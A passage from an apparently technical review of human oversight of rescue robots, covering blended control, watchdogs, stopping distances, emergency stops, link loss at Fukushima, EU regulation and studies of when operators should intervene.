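In a doorway test, twelve people each drove a small TurtleBot around a bucket and through a door eight times: once by hand, once with blending, and six times with blending and an added fault. The fault was either a command delay of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds, or an odometry error that disturbed the software's steering by 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 radians per second. People took significantly longer with every delay, and with the two larger odometry errors, than they did with undisturbed blending. Nobody drove by hand with these faults in the timed runs, so we can't tell from the test whether blending helped. Abou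 Allaban and colleagues mention informal trials in which the delayed robot was almost impossible to steer accurately without blending, which is plausible, but they give no figures.

Fourteen people then drove a larger robot, a Clearpath Jackal, that had real faults. Its motion sensor was defective, and a weak wireless link delayed commands by 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Half the tests took place in a construction area and half in narrow laboratory corridors, with people walking about. Everyone reached the goal without a collision. The software resisted drivers who left the route it had planned, and most roughly followed it in the end. If they didn't, the software planned a new path to match the direction they had chosen.

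Driving times with blending did not differ significantly from those with manual control (p = 0.81 in the construction area and p = 0.094 in the laboratory, with a threshold of 0.05). The researchers nevertheless concluded that blending made operators faster. With only seven tests in each place, they could easily have missed a real speedup or slowdown. The drivers could also see the robot directly, though the researchers had asked them to use the screen.

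Blending the operator's commands with the software's is probably most useful for small corrections on a route the operator accepts. An operator who thinks the software is wrong about the ground needs full control.

### Manual control and command priority

On many robots, several programs can send velocity messages. If the planner sends 0.4 m/s forward while the operator's joystick sends a stop, and both messages reach the motors twenty times a second, the robot will repeatedly jerk forward and stop. Engineers prevent this with a selector, a program that passes on only the messages from the highest-ranking source. A widely used selector for ROS is twist_mux.

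Each source has a priority and a timeout. Suppose the joystick has priority 100, the planner has priority 10, and both have a timeout of half a second. While the joystick keeps sending messages, the selector drops everything from the planner. Once the joystick has sent no messages for half a second, the planner's messages go through again. The selector can also accept a lock, a signal that blocks every source below a chosen priority, which is one way to build a pause button.

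Returning control to the planner automatically can be dangerous. An operator might steer the robot away from a hole that the planner hasn't detected, then let go of the stick to look at the map. Half a second later, the robot could turn back towards the hole. A safer design stays in manual mode until the operator presses a button to hand control back. The planner should then calculate a new path from the robot's current position, since otherwise the robot may first drive back to its old path.

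A selector doesn't protect against messages stopping altogether. Some motor controllers keep carrying out the last speed they received, even after the program that sent it has crashed. Robots therefore have watchdogs, which are timers that halt the robot when commands or link signals stop arriving. Each new message restarts the timer. The watchdog on velocity messages should be as close to the motors as possible, so that it still works when programs further up the chain have failed.

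A robot that plans its own movements needs a separate watchdog for the link to the operator. Its planner usually runs on board and keeps producing velocity commands after the radio has failed, so the watchdog at the motors won't trigger.

Setting the timer involves a compromise. Suppose the operator's computer sends ten link signals a second, and the robot halts when five in a row are missing. At 0.4 m/s, it travels 0.2 m before the watchdog reacts and another 8 cm while braking at 1 m/s². That is already more than the 0.2 m of clearance in the wall example. If the link loses 10% of the signals at random, the robot will halt for no good reason about once every three hours. At 30%, it will do so about once a minute. Waiting for ten missing signals would cut this to about once in seven hours, but the robot would travel nearly half a metre before stopping. (Real radio links tend to lose signals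 in bursts, so false stops would be more frequent than this.)

A hold-to-run switch lets the robot move only while the operator keeps a button pressed. The robot stops if they let go, drop the controller or faint. Some industrial versions have three positions and also stop the machine when the person squeezes too hard, because frightened people may clench their hands. A wireless controller sends repeated messages to show that the button is still pressed, so the switch depends on a watchdog to stop the robot when the link fails. The switch suits manual driving and short, risky movements, but holding it down through a half-hour search is tiring, and people may start taping the button down.

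### How far the robot travels before it stops

If a hole comes into view, the robot keeps moving while the picture travels to the operator, while the operator reacts and while the command travels back. Only then does it begin to brake. The total stopping distance is

v × (video delay + reaction time + link delay) + v²/2a

where v is the speed and a the braking deceleration. Take a video delay of 0.5 seconds, a reaction time of 0.7 and a link delay of 0.3, which makes 1.5 seconds in total. At 0.4 m/s, with braking at 1 m/s², the robot covers 0.6 m before it starts to brake and 0.08 m while braking.

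| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.02 m | 0.32 m |
| 0.4 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.08 m | 0.68 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 1.20 m | 0.32 m | 1.52 m |
| 1.6 m/s | 2.40 m | 1.28 m | 3.68 m |

The last row is the top speed that Nuclear Engineering International gives for Quince, a Japanese tracked rescue robot. At the lower speeds, nearly all the stopping distance comes from the delays, so driving more slowly or shortening the video delay would help, but better brakes would make little difference.

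The camera in the wall example can't see the floor closer than 1.25 m, and the robot's front edge is 0.25 m ahead of the camera. A hole therefore drops out of the picture when it is 1 m in front of the robot. If the operator responds to that last glimpse at 0.4 m/s, the robot stops 0.32 m short of the hole. At 0.8 m/s, its front edge ends up half a metre past the rim. The highest speed at which the robot can stop within a distance s, with a total delay T, is

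v = √(a²T² + 2as) − aT

For s = 1 m, this gives 0.56 m/s. For the 0.2 m between the robot and the side of the opening, it gives 0.13 m/s, which is slower than most operators would want to drive.

These figures assume the operator is watching the screen with a thumb on the button. Someone who supervises a robot while doing other things needs much longer. Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments with highly automated river vessels, which suggest that taking over can take more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. A robot moving at 0.4 m/s covers 8 m in 20 seconds. Stopping a robot takes less understanding than steering a ship, so a supervisor who gets an alarm should usually stop the robot first, then work out what is going on.

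A sensor on the robot avoids most of the delay. If it detects an obstacle and triggers a stop within 0.1 seconds, the stopping distance at 0.4 m/s is 0.12 m. But an ordinary forward-facing distance sensor won't detect a hole that the operator might see.

### Emergency stops

The stop switch on the Hector UI screen is unsuitable for critical situations because it sends its signal through ROS and the standard network. The signal has to pass through the operator's computer, the radio link and several programs on the robot. A video stream can fill the link and delay the signal. If the network loses the signal and sends it again, the stop may come a second too late. The program that should receive the signal may also have crashed, perhaps because of the same fault that made the operator press the switch.

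The hardware stop buttons work independently of all this. They send their state to a program so that the operator can see which one someone has pressed, but they don't depend on that program to trigger.

A wireless emergency stop is safer if it works by ending a signal rather than sending one. The operator's handset continuously transmits permission to run, and a receiver on the robot keeps the motors on only while that signal arrives. Pressing the button, a flat battery or a thick concrete wall will all cut off the signal. The robot therefore stops whenever the stop system fails, but it will also stop in places where nobody can reach it.

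Stopping a robot's motors can be unsafe. An emergency stop can cut the power immediately (stop category 0) or brake under power before cutting it (category 1). A legged robot needs its motors to stand, so its legs fold when the power is cut, and on rubble it may roll off a slab or land on someone. Boston Dynamics' programming interface for Spot therefore offers both an immediate cut and a stop in which the robot tries to sit down first. Sitting down requires working motors and fairly level ground. If the fault is in the software that controls the legs, the immediate cut may be the only stop that works.

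A tracked robot won't fall over when the power goes, but on a slope it may slide. Without power, some drives turn freely and the robot rolls downhill. Brakes that close by spring force when the power fails prevent this, but locked tracks hold only if

tan β < μ

where β is the angle of the slope and μ the coefficient of friction between track and ground. With μ = 0.6, the robot slides on anything steeper than about 31°. Braking also gets much worse just below that limit. On the way down, the greatest possible deceleration is g(μ cos β − sin β), where g is 9.81 m/s². On a 25° slope this is 1.2 m/s², and the robot needs 7 cm to brake from 0.4 m/s. At 30° it is only 0.19 m/s², and the robot needs 42 cm. Loose debris can also give way under the tracks, which the formula doesn't include.

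The 2015 edition of ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the stop to be available at all times and to override all other functions in every operating mode, without impairing other protective functions. The stop must be category 0 or 1, so a robot that halts with its motors still powered has not made an emergency stop as the standard defines it. The button has to stay engaged until a person deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Under the standard, the emergency stop is a backup, so a manufacturer can't use one to replace other safety measures.

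A person has to reset an emergency stop at the device that triggered it, a rule that makes more sense in a factory than inside a collapsed building. Resetting is easy if the operator pressed the button on the handset, but if falling debris hits the red button on the robot's back, the robot stays where it is until someone reaches it. Designers can put a guard around the button, but people working next to the robot still have to be able to press it quickly.

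### Losing the link

Quince is the best-known example of a rescue robot that its operators couldn't recover. It started work at the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in June 2011. Radio signals didn't get through inside the reactor buildings, so operators controlled it through a long cable. On 20 October 2011, it surveyed the reactor 2 building and got stuck on the third floor on its way out.

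Accounts of what happened differ slightly. Nuclear Engineering International wrote in August 2012 that the communication cable had snagged. Asahi Shimbun's *Disaster relief robot Quince stuck in Fukushima reactor* reports that the robot became immobile first and lost communication later. Kon writes in *New robots to be sent into nuke plant where first failed* that it suddenly shut down and lost all communication. A snagged cable could explain most of this, since it might have held the robot back and then broken. The order matters for designing a remedy, because a robot could drive itself back if it had only lost its link, but not if it were caught on its own cable.

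Nobody could simply walk in and free the robot. Nuclear Engineering International had earlier reported radiation of 40 millisieverts an hour on the third floor. At that rate, a worker would reach 50 millisieverts, a common legal limit for one year, in an hour and a quarter.

The developers gave the next robots radios as well as cables, and automatic cable winders to prevent tangles. Kon reports that they planned to send two robots, so that if one shut down, the other could drive up and restart it by radio. The radio signal would only have to cover the few metres between the robots, rather than get through the building. This is a good solution, but it requires a spare robot that can reach the same place.

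Cables cause less trouble if the robot lays them down as it goes, because they lie still behind it. *A Search-and-Rescue Robot System for Remotely Sensing the Underground Coal Mine Environment* describes a robot that carries 1 km of optical fibre on a reel. The robot first drops a relay box, which connects by Wi-Fi to the operator or to another robot, and then unreels the fibre as it drives on. Two robots in series can extend the connection to 2 km, but a falling slab can still cut the fibre.

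Every robot needs a rule for what to do when the link to its operator fails. The simplest rule is to stop, which suits a robot on stable ground. A robot that can drive itself might retrace its route until the signal returns, but this relies on a correct pose estimate and an open route back. It could also finish its task and then return, but nobody could override it in the meantime.

Christensen and colleagues' vessel returns to automatic control if it loses the signal during a handover to the operator. This makes sense on water, where a vessel without commands would drift and the software can hold its position. The same rule could be dangerous on a rescue robot. If the operator was taking over because the robot was heading for a hole, losing the signal would make the robot continue toward it. A ground robot should stop if it loses the signal during a handover, unless it is on a slope where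 it can't stop safely.

Teams can practise operating robots over poor radio links. TU Dortmund has developed a system called vSTING that degrades a robot's radio link in a controlled way, and the RoboCup rescue competition has used it since 2022. Teams earn bonus points for completing tasks with the degraded link. The 2026 winners, from FH Wels in Austria, had trained with a copy of the system that they built themselves.

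### What European law requires

The Northern Ireland Assembly notes that the EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. The regulation contains rules for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that can travel and work safely without an operator constantly involved. HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, points manufacturers to section 3.2.4 of the regulation's Annex III, which covers supervision.

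Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from it remotely. This information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and surroundings and warn of dangers that need intervention. The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only if they can see the area directly or on a screen and the protective devices are working. The machine must not operate autonomously when the supervisory function is inactive.

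These rules suit a warehouse better than a collapsed building. A camera covered in dust does not give a complete and accurate view. Read strictly, the last rule would also stop a robot from driving itself back after losing its link. The words "where relevant" give manufacturers some discretion, and a rescue robot's maker could argue that stopping in a void is the greater risk. Separate rules, carried over from the old directive, cover machines that a person drives remotely. These machines must stop automatically if an expected signal fails to arrive within a set time, so the law requires them to have a watchdog.

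The Regulation has no general exception for rescue equipment, so a ground robot sold to a European fire brigade after January 2027 appears to fall under it. It exempts aircraft, including drones, and machines designed specifically for the military or police. It also exempts machines in nuclear installations if complying with the Regulation could undermine nuclear safety, an exemption that might cover a robot like Quince.

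Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets broader rules on human oversight, but only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. The designer would have to work out what a safe state is for a robot on rubble.

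Article 14 largely no longer applies directly to rescue robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, this exempts machinery from the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, when the law entered into force, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

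AI-specific safety rules are supposed to follow under the Machinery Regulation instead. Intertek, a testing company, warns that the Regulation's start date is fixed but the detailed rules are still to come. A manufacturer designing a rescue robot for 2027 therefore has to meet the supervision rules without knowing exactly what the EU will require of the robot's AI.

A robot that sorts casualties by urgency is a possible exception. The AI Act's own list of high-risk uses includes triage of patients in emergency care. Article 14 would then apply to the triage software from 2 December 2027, but probably not to the software that drives the robot.

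## When operators step in and whether it helps

An operator with a stop button and a joystick still faces the harder problem of deciding when to use them. Stepping in early can interrupt a robot that was about to free itself, and waiting too long can let it fall. There is surprisingly little direct evidence on this, and the best comes from a recent simulator study and a set of paired field missions, both by the same Australian research group.

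### Four simulated tunnels

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested how experience changes the way people supervise a search robot. The researchers, most of them from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recruited 27 staff and PhD students. Eleven were novices, eleven knew something about robotics but had never used this simulator, and five were experienced. They watched a simulated tracked robot explore four unknown tunnels, on a screen that showed a 3D map with the robot's planned path, its camera images and its status. Participants could place one waypoint per tunnel when they thought the robot needed help.

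The researchers planned one failure per tunnel. In three of them the robot got stuck, once in a narrow passage, once in a dead end, and once near an obstacle after struggling with a slope. In the fourth, scenario 3, it turned into a long stretch it had already explored instead of a shorter, unexplored one beside it. Everyone saw the same recorded run up to the moment they placed the waypoint. The run then ended, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

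| Group | People | When they stepped in | Area covered, compared with the robot alone | Average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 11 | earliest | no significant difference (p = 0.13) | 7.0 |
| Intermediates | 11 | later, closer to the planned failure | more | 4.2 |
| Experienced | 5 | later, closer to the planned failure | more | 6.8 |

Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. More experienced people gave the robot time to recover on its own. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved a problem in that time.

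The groups also chose different directions for their waypoints, though most people at every experience level placed them near the robot. Experienced participants pointed the robot away from the trouble. Novices and intermediates often pointed it the wrong way, and in the first tunnel they sent it into the narrow passage.

In scenario 3, the robot did better alone than with human help. It drove without serious trouble until it made a mistake near the end of the mission, which only a few people noticed and corrected. Operators have very little to react to when a robot drives smoothly in the wrong direction.

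Novices were as confident in their interventions as experienced people were, although the novices' interventions had no measurable benefit. This suggests that confidence is a poor basis for deciding who may override a robot.

### How far to trust the tunnel results

Allowing only one waypoint per tunnel made the comparison cleaner, but it was probably hard on the novices and may explain part of their poor result. An operator who stepped in early could not do so again when the robot reached the planned failure, although a real mission would have allowed it.

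Five experienced people are also very few, though Jiang and colleagues included everyone they could find. Only 19 of the 27 participants gave usable confidence ratings. (The article counts seven intermediates among them, but seven whole-number ratings can't average 4.17. Six can.)

A more basic statistical problem is that the analysis treated every trial as if it came from a different person. Twenty-seven people in four tunnels make 108 trials, and three groups in four tunnels make 12 combinations. The analysis reports 108 − 12 = 96 residual degrees of freedom, which would be correct only if all 108 trials were independent. A naturally impatient person is counted four times, so the p-values for differences between groups are likely to be too small.

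The comparison with the robot alone is weaker still. Its 96 residual degrees of freedom imply 112 trials in 16 combinations, so there was apparently just one unaided run per tunnel. With only four such runs, a p-value of 0.13 leaves open whether novices help.

Some of the published numbers also can't be right. The article reports p < 0.001 for the advantage of the two better groups over novices and the robot, but the overall test gave F = 2.97. With that value, even the largest possible difference between two groups would have a p-value of about 0.004 before correction for multiple comparisons. The figures for waypoint position are also inconsistent. The printed sums of squares give F = 11.7 for the effect of the tunnel, not the reported 35.97, and F = 4.1 for the interaction between tunnel and experience, not the reported 0.12. If 4.1 is correct, the effect of experience on waypoint placement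 depended on the tunnel, contrary to the article's conclusion.

The timing result is the best supported, because its numbers roughly agree with each other and everyone reacted to the same recordings. But experience explained only about a tenth of the variation in timing that remained after accounting for differences between the tunnels, so many novices must have waited longer than some experts.

### The same course with and without an operator

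Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, studied real robots. Their team had tied for the top score in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in searching tunnels, caves and underground buildings, but placed second on the tie-break. The article covers 16 missions, including four hour-long runs in natural caves that the researchers analysed afterwards. The operators drove by hand for only 3.6% of the time in those four runs, which made the researchers wonder how much the robots needed them.

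The other twelve missions tested this directly. Each lasted 30 minutes and took place at a site in Brisbane with ramps, rocks, loose ground and narrow gaps. Three or four robots, some tracked and some Spots, searched for 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. Two expert operators each ran every course twice. On the first run, they could drive the robots, set waypoints and mark areas to search first. On the second, they could only check the robots' detections and report them for scoring.

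| Course | Operator | Objects found with operator control | Objects found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | B | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | A | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | B | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | A | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | B | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | 90 of 96 | 79 of 96 |

Robinson and colleagues report that the robots found 81 objects in the autonomous runs, but their tables add up to 79. The difference seems to be two objects that the robots found after the 30 minutes were up.

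One pair of runs accounts for seven of the eleven extra objects. In operator A's autonomous run on course 2, a robot got past a tight gap created by an obstacle, but the software then assigned it no task on the other side. The operator thought a couple of waypoints would probably have been enough to get it going again. Operator B's autonomous run on the same course found 14 objects. The average gain of about two objects per mission is therefore misleading, because the operator added little or nothing in most runs, while in one run a few seconds of help might have doubled the score.

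With operator control, the robots also covered 11% more ground and found their first object 38 seconds sooner. The researchers report a 34% reduction in safety-related stops, but they counted only two with operator control and three without, so the difference could easily be chance.

The operators drove the robots by joystick for only about two minutes per mission. The robots moved by themselves 70% of the time, on tasks or in areas that the operator had chosen.

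### What stepping in cost

New detections, as well as robots, had to wait for the operator's attention. When operators were also directing the robots, they took 1 minute 43 seconds on average to look at a new detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could only watch. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to report it, compared with 31 seconds.

In the first mission, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds. The operator looked at the detection ten minutes later and reported it after almost 14 minutes. In the matching autonomous run, the robots took 4 minutes 19 seconds to find the mannequin, but the operator reported it in less than eight minutes, which would have been better for someone trapped under rubble.

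This comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody had told the operators to report quickly, and the autonomous run always came second, so the operator had already seen the same objects in the same places and would recognise them faster. Still, steering robots probably leaves less time for looking at their pictures, and both operators rated the runs in which they controlled the robots as significantly more demanding.

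Intervention also damaged robots. One operator recalled a cave run in which the operators lost confidence in the software and took over, and the robots rolled over and broke. On course 3, the robots in one autonomous run found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner than they had with the operators' help. After watching such runs, both operators were more inclined to leave the robots alone. But one of them watched a Spot robot walk into a grassy area and fall, and said he would have pulled it out.

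Each operator had already done about 100 runs, and a safety observer with a stop button followed every robot. One operator said he didn't concentrate much on safety because he knew other people were watching, but no observer would be walking behind the robot in a collapsed building.

### Operator errors at the Robotics Challenge

At the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals in 2015, operators had far more to do than they do now, and their mistakes had correspondingly serious consequences. Teams could submit explanations afterwards of what had gone wrong, and *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues) collects them. Each of the top six teams had made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task.

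Hurrying affected the operators, but the researchers found no evidence for their suspicion that some robots fell because they moved too fast. One team told its operators to aim for a fast time, and its robot, CHIMP, fell even though it ran on tracks and was supposed to be hard to knock over. Atkeson's own team, WPI-CMU, told its operators not to rush. Its two-legged robot never fell, although it finished its first run only about 30 seconds before the one-hour limit.

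*NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes a typical mistake. In the team's second run, an operator triggered the wrong motion, and the interface had no protection against dangerous commands. In the same run, the robot got tangled in debris. The crew had never practised this, and by the time they worked out what to do, the motors were overheating.

WPI-CMU had software that could stop the robot before the operator noticed a problem. It tracked a quantity called the capture point, the spot on the ground where the robot would have to put its weight to come to rest. In a simple model, this is at

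ξ = x + v · √(h/g)

where x is the position of the robot's centre of mass, v its speed, h its height above the ground and g is 9.81 m/s². If the centre of mass is 1 m up and moving forward at 0.3 m/s, the capture point is about 10 cm ahead of it. If this is beyond the robot's toes, it will topple unless it takes a step. Watching only the centre of mass gave a warning too late because that leaves out the speed. The team also corrected the capture point for outside forces, such as the push from a tool pressed against a wall.

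During the drilling task, the robot began to push itself over. The software froze it, and the operator remotely moved it back to a stable position under manual control. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues present this combination of automatic stop and remote rescue in *NO FALLS, NO RESETS* as their main strategy for avoiding failures that required someone to walk up to the robot. It worked because the frozen robot could stay upright while the operator decided what to do, which won't be true on every surface.

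The reports were voluntary, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. The robots also got as far as they did because of their operators. Atkeson and colleagues, whose operators still made errors after months of practice, concluded that better interfaces would improve results more cheaply than better robots. They suggested that the best interface might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button.

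### Situation awareness and crew size

Many operator errors begin with a wrong idea of what is happening. Researchers use the term situation awareness for knowing what is around the robot, what state it is in and what is likely to happen next. Drury, Scholtz and Yanco analysed teams at two rescue-robot competitions and traced problems to operators who didn't know enough about their robot's status.

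In *Moonlight in Miami*, Burke (2004) recorded what five operators and their teammates told each other during a 16-hour disaster drill with hand-driven robots. When operators couldn't make sense of the picture, they coped by asking teammates for help. Together they compared the robot's view with what they already knew about the site and decided where to search next. Burke concluded that searching with a robot is a team task.

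One person managed up to four robots in Robinson and colleagues' missions, but those robots drove themselves, so the operator didn't have to understand every metre of ground. One of the operators thought that four robots would be about the limit for a half-hour mission on a course of that size. According to another comment, an operator who picks up the joystick for one robot can't do anything else. The limit can therefore drop suddenly, and a crew that is large enough while everything works can be too small when two robots get stuck at once.

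Robinson and colleagues also cite work by Robin Murphy for the claim that human operators contribute to more than half of all robot failures. But people drove most of the robots by hand in the deployments Murphy documented, so an operator could have contributed to almost any failure. The figure is therefore weak evidence for keeping people away from the controls.

### Sixty-five minutes in a mock nuclear plant

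Some emergency services still normally drive their robots by hand. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-day exercise with KHG, the organisation that the German nuclear industry set up to respond to accidents. KHG's operators control its entire large fleet of robots remotely, without any autonomous assistance.

The researchers joined as trainee operators. Their main robot, Telemax, had flippers and an arm. They had to drive it to a mock-up of a contaminated room, catch the door handle with a wire loop, and pull the door open while reversing. They then had to drive up a steep ramp at the door, find an object the size of an AA battery, put it in a shielded container and leave the same way. A small second robot followed with a camera so that the crew could see Telemax from outside. KHG uses a camera robot like this on every mission,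 with a separate operator for each robot.

Three people each attempted the mission, which took about 65 minutes on average. Two of them needed extra help, and a team member standing nearby had to talk the operator through getting the robot out safely. Nobody could have stood that close to the robot on a contaminated site. The trainees made more unnecessary movements as they got tired.

Chiou and colleagues attribute the difficulties to the demands on the operator's attention. The cameras had a narrow view and the picture quality varied, and the arm was hard to control even with a good picture. They recommend variable autonomy, in which the operator can hand some of the work to software and take it back. The recommendation is reasonable, but the exercise didn't test it because no robot had any autonomy. The evidence is also informal, drawn from the notes, photos and conversations of people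 who were learning to drive the robot.

### Long watches

When the software drives, the operator's problem shifts from tiredness to staying alert, because people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. In a laboratory test from the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour.

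None of the rescue studies here ran long enough with few enough problems to test this. Robinson and colleagues saw no sign that their operators were losing interest, but each run lasted only 30 minutes, and the operator had a steady supply of detections to review. Even so, one operator admitted reporting some objects late because he was "distracted by robots doing cool things".

More reliable robots may make it harder for operators to stay alert. SAFARI's operators took over about once every eight minutes, often enough to keep them alert. If a robot needed help only once every five hours, its operator might not touch the controls for hours, then have a few seconds to notice a hole. Reviewing detections could help by giving the operator useful work, but it also takes their eyes off the path.

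### Mode confusion

Mode confusion happens when an operator acts as if the robot were in a different control mode than it is. It can happen even when the operator is paying attention. For example, an operator may let go of the joystick expecting the robot to stay put, when it is about to return to autonomous driving.

The evidence for mode errors in rescue work is mostly indirect. Hector UI uses a separate screen colour for arm control in response to such errors. Telemax has separate modes for its wheels, its flippers, both together, its cameras and its arm, all on one touchscreen, and the trainees found the control unit cumbersome. But no study here counted how often operators mistook the mode, so it isn't clear how many "wrong motion" errors are mode errors.

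Software can also fail to recognise what a person is doing. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) studied a coffee-making robot in everyday use and counted 43 errors in 39 encounters. Some happened because people tried to help and did the wrong thing. The robot could not recognise the help, and the people blamed the robot. Participants also mistook some of the robot's deliberate actions, such as its firm grip on the cups, for errors. A rescue crew could similarly misjudge a robot that is backing up to get a better run at a step.

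### Robots that ask for help

If people can't watch closely for hours, the robot could alert them when it needs help. Most people in the tunnel study preferred that help begin with an explicit request from the robot. The article doesn't give the count, but its test result is consistent with 16 or 17 of the 27 participants. Jiang and colleagues write that novices had the strongest preference for this, but the effect of experience wasn't significant.

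One of Robinson and colleagues' expert operators also wanted alerts, because he had no way of knowing that a robot had a motor fault until he happened to check on it and saw that it hadn't moved. According to The Robot Report, Team IHMC, the runner-up at the Robotics Challenge, let the operator take control when the robot seemed unable to proceed or its software predicted a problem.

Some requests need only simple software. Jiang and colleagues counted an intervention as timely if the robot had reached a failure point and been stuck for ten seconds. A timer could detect most of that by checking whether the robot has a task but isn't making progress. A similar check for robots with nothing left to do might have prevented the poor result in the run that found only seven objects.

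The hard cases are those where the software detects nothing wrong. In scenario 3, for example, the robot was making steady progress through a tunnel it had already explored. One operator in the field missions pointed out that Spot's sensors were too coarse to pick up dangerous gaps between big rocks, so it couldn't have asked for help before stepping into one. Alerts may also encourage automation bias, with crews taking silence to mean that all is well. Nobody in the tunnel study used a robot that asked for help, so the result is about what people want. Whether requests would have improved the timing of their interventions is unknown.

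### More intervention or less

A rough calculation helps to explain why sensible operators disagree. Let p be the probability that the robot really needs help. Let G be the time saved by helping when it does, and L the time lost by interfering when it doesn't. Stepping in is worthwhile on average if

p > L / (G + L)

Suppose an unnecessary waypoint wastes 30 seconds and a necessary one saves five minutes. The operator should then send a waypoint if the chance of real trouble is above 9%. Taking over by hand is riskier. If it adds a 10% chance of rolling the robot over and losing the last 20 minutes of the mission, the expected loss grows by two minutes. The threshold rises to 33% if this risk applies only when the takeover was unnecessary, and to about 45% if it applies every time. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same operator might reasonably send waypoints early but hesitate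 to take over with the joystick.

Apart from the occasional accident, a reason to intervene less is that waiting for people is slow. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019), a study of a robot for dealing with improvised bombs, found that operator pauses took up half of the task time even in the best case. In one run the robot waited more than 13 minutes. But waiting also gives the robot time to recover, and experienced people in the tunnels used that time well.

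Operators have the most reason to intervene more often when the robot couldn't recover from a mistake. A robot in a dead end can wait a minute for help, but one driving towards a hole may fall in by then. Because a robot travels some distance before it stops, an operator who waits for certainty will often be too late. On most ground, an unnecessary stop wastes a few seconds, so even a small chance of a fall justifies stopping.

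The operator's experience also matters. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) notes that the robot operators at Fukushima had received only brief training. The best results in this area come from two people with about 100 missions each. Many fire brigades will have operators more like the novices in Jiang and colleagues' study, who stepped in early, aimed badly and felt confident.

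Such a crew could sensibly let anyone watching stop the robot, but leave steering to people who have practised on it. People can also supply information that the software lacks, such as the weather alert in the LLM-CRF article. A novice may drive poorly but still be right about where the robot should go, for example because they know that someone heard knocking behind a wall.

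## How drift on rubble weakens human oversight

An operator who checks a path on a screen relies on the robot moving roughly as ordered and on its pose estimate being roughly right. On rubble, either condition can fail within a few metres. Tracks spin on dust and loose brick, feet slide off slabs, and the heap can settle under the robot's weight.

### Off the path, misplaced, or out of date

In execution drift, the robot leaves its planned path and the pose estimate shows this. For example, a robot might slide down a tilted slab while its laser scanner keeps track of the walls. The software can then steer the robot back, and the operator can see on the map that it is off the planned path.

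In estimation drift, the pose estimate becomes wrong. The robot slides off its path, but the software still places it on the path and makes no correction. This is more dangerous than execution drift because the planner, the collision check and the operator's map view all use the same wrong pose. A slip causes only execution drift if another sensor detects it, but the estimate drifts too if the software counts the movement of the tracks as movement over the ground.

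The map can also go out of date even when the pose estimate is perfect. On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake hit southern Türkiye at 04:17, and a magnitude 7.7 aftershock followed at 13:24. A map made that morning could have been wrong by the afternoon. *D'RespNeT* (Sirma, Plastropoulos and colleagues, 2025) labels openings in drone images of disaster sites as accessible or blocked. It describes an interface that changes an opening's colour when an aftershock changes its state, but someone has to fly the drone again first. A ground robot can also make its own map outdated by pushing debris aside.

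### What slip does to speed and turning

The slip ratio of a track compares how fast the track runs with how fast that side of the robot moves over the ground:

s = (u − g)/u

Here u is the speed of the track and g is the speed over the ground. The value of s is 0 with perfect grip, 1 when the track spins on the spot, and negative when the robot drags the track along faster than the motor turns it.

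Focchi, Fontanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-Kinematic Trajectory Control and Planning of Tracked Vehicles*, give the equations for a tracked farm robot. They express slip as a difference in speed, but with slip ratios their equations become

v = [u_R(1 − s_R) + u_L(1 − s_L)]/2

ω = [u_R(1 − s_R) − u_L(1 − s_L)]/b

where v is the forward speed, ω the turning rate and b the distance between the tracks. The table applies them to the earlier example of a left turn, with tracks 0.4 m apart running at 0.5 m/s on the right and 0.3 m/s on the left.

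| Slip | Forward speed | Turning rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 m/s | 0.50 rad/s |
| 15% on both tracks | 0.34 m/s | 0.43 rad/s |
| 10% on the right track only | 0.38 m/s | 0.38 rad/s |
| 10% on the right track, −10% on the left | 0.39 m/s | 0.30 rad/s |

In the last row, the robot loses less than 3% of its speed but 40% of its turning rate. If it relied on timing to make a 90° turn, it would stop at 54°. The turning rate falls much more than the speed because it depends on the small difference between two larger speeds.

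The last row also shows the most realistic kind of slip in a turn. Focchi and colleagues explain that a track can't roll sideways, so a tracked robot has to skid its tracks across the ground whenever it turns. The ground resists the skid, so the outer track runs faster than the ground passes beneath it and the inner track runs slower. On loose ground, the resistance changes as the tracks dig in, catch on a brick or break free.

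A robot can also slide sideways without turning. The angle α between the direction it faces and the direction it moves is given by

tan α = sideways speed / forward speed.

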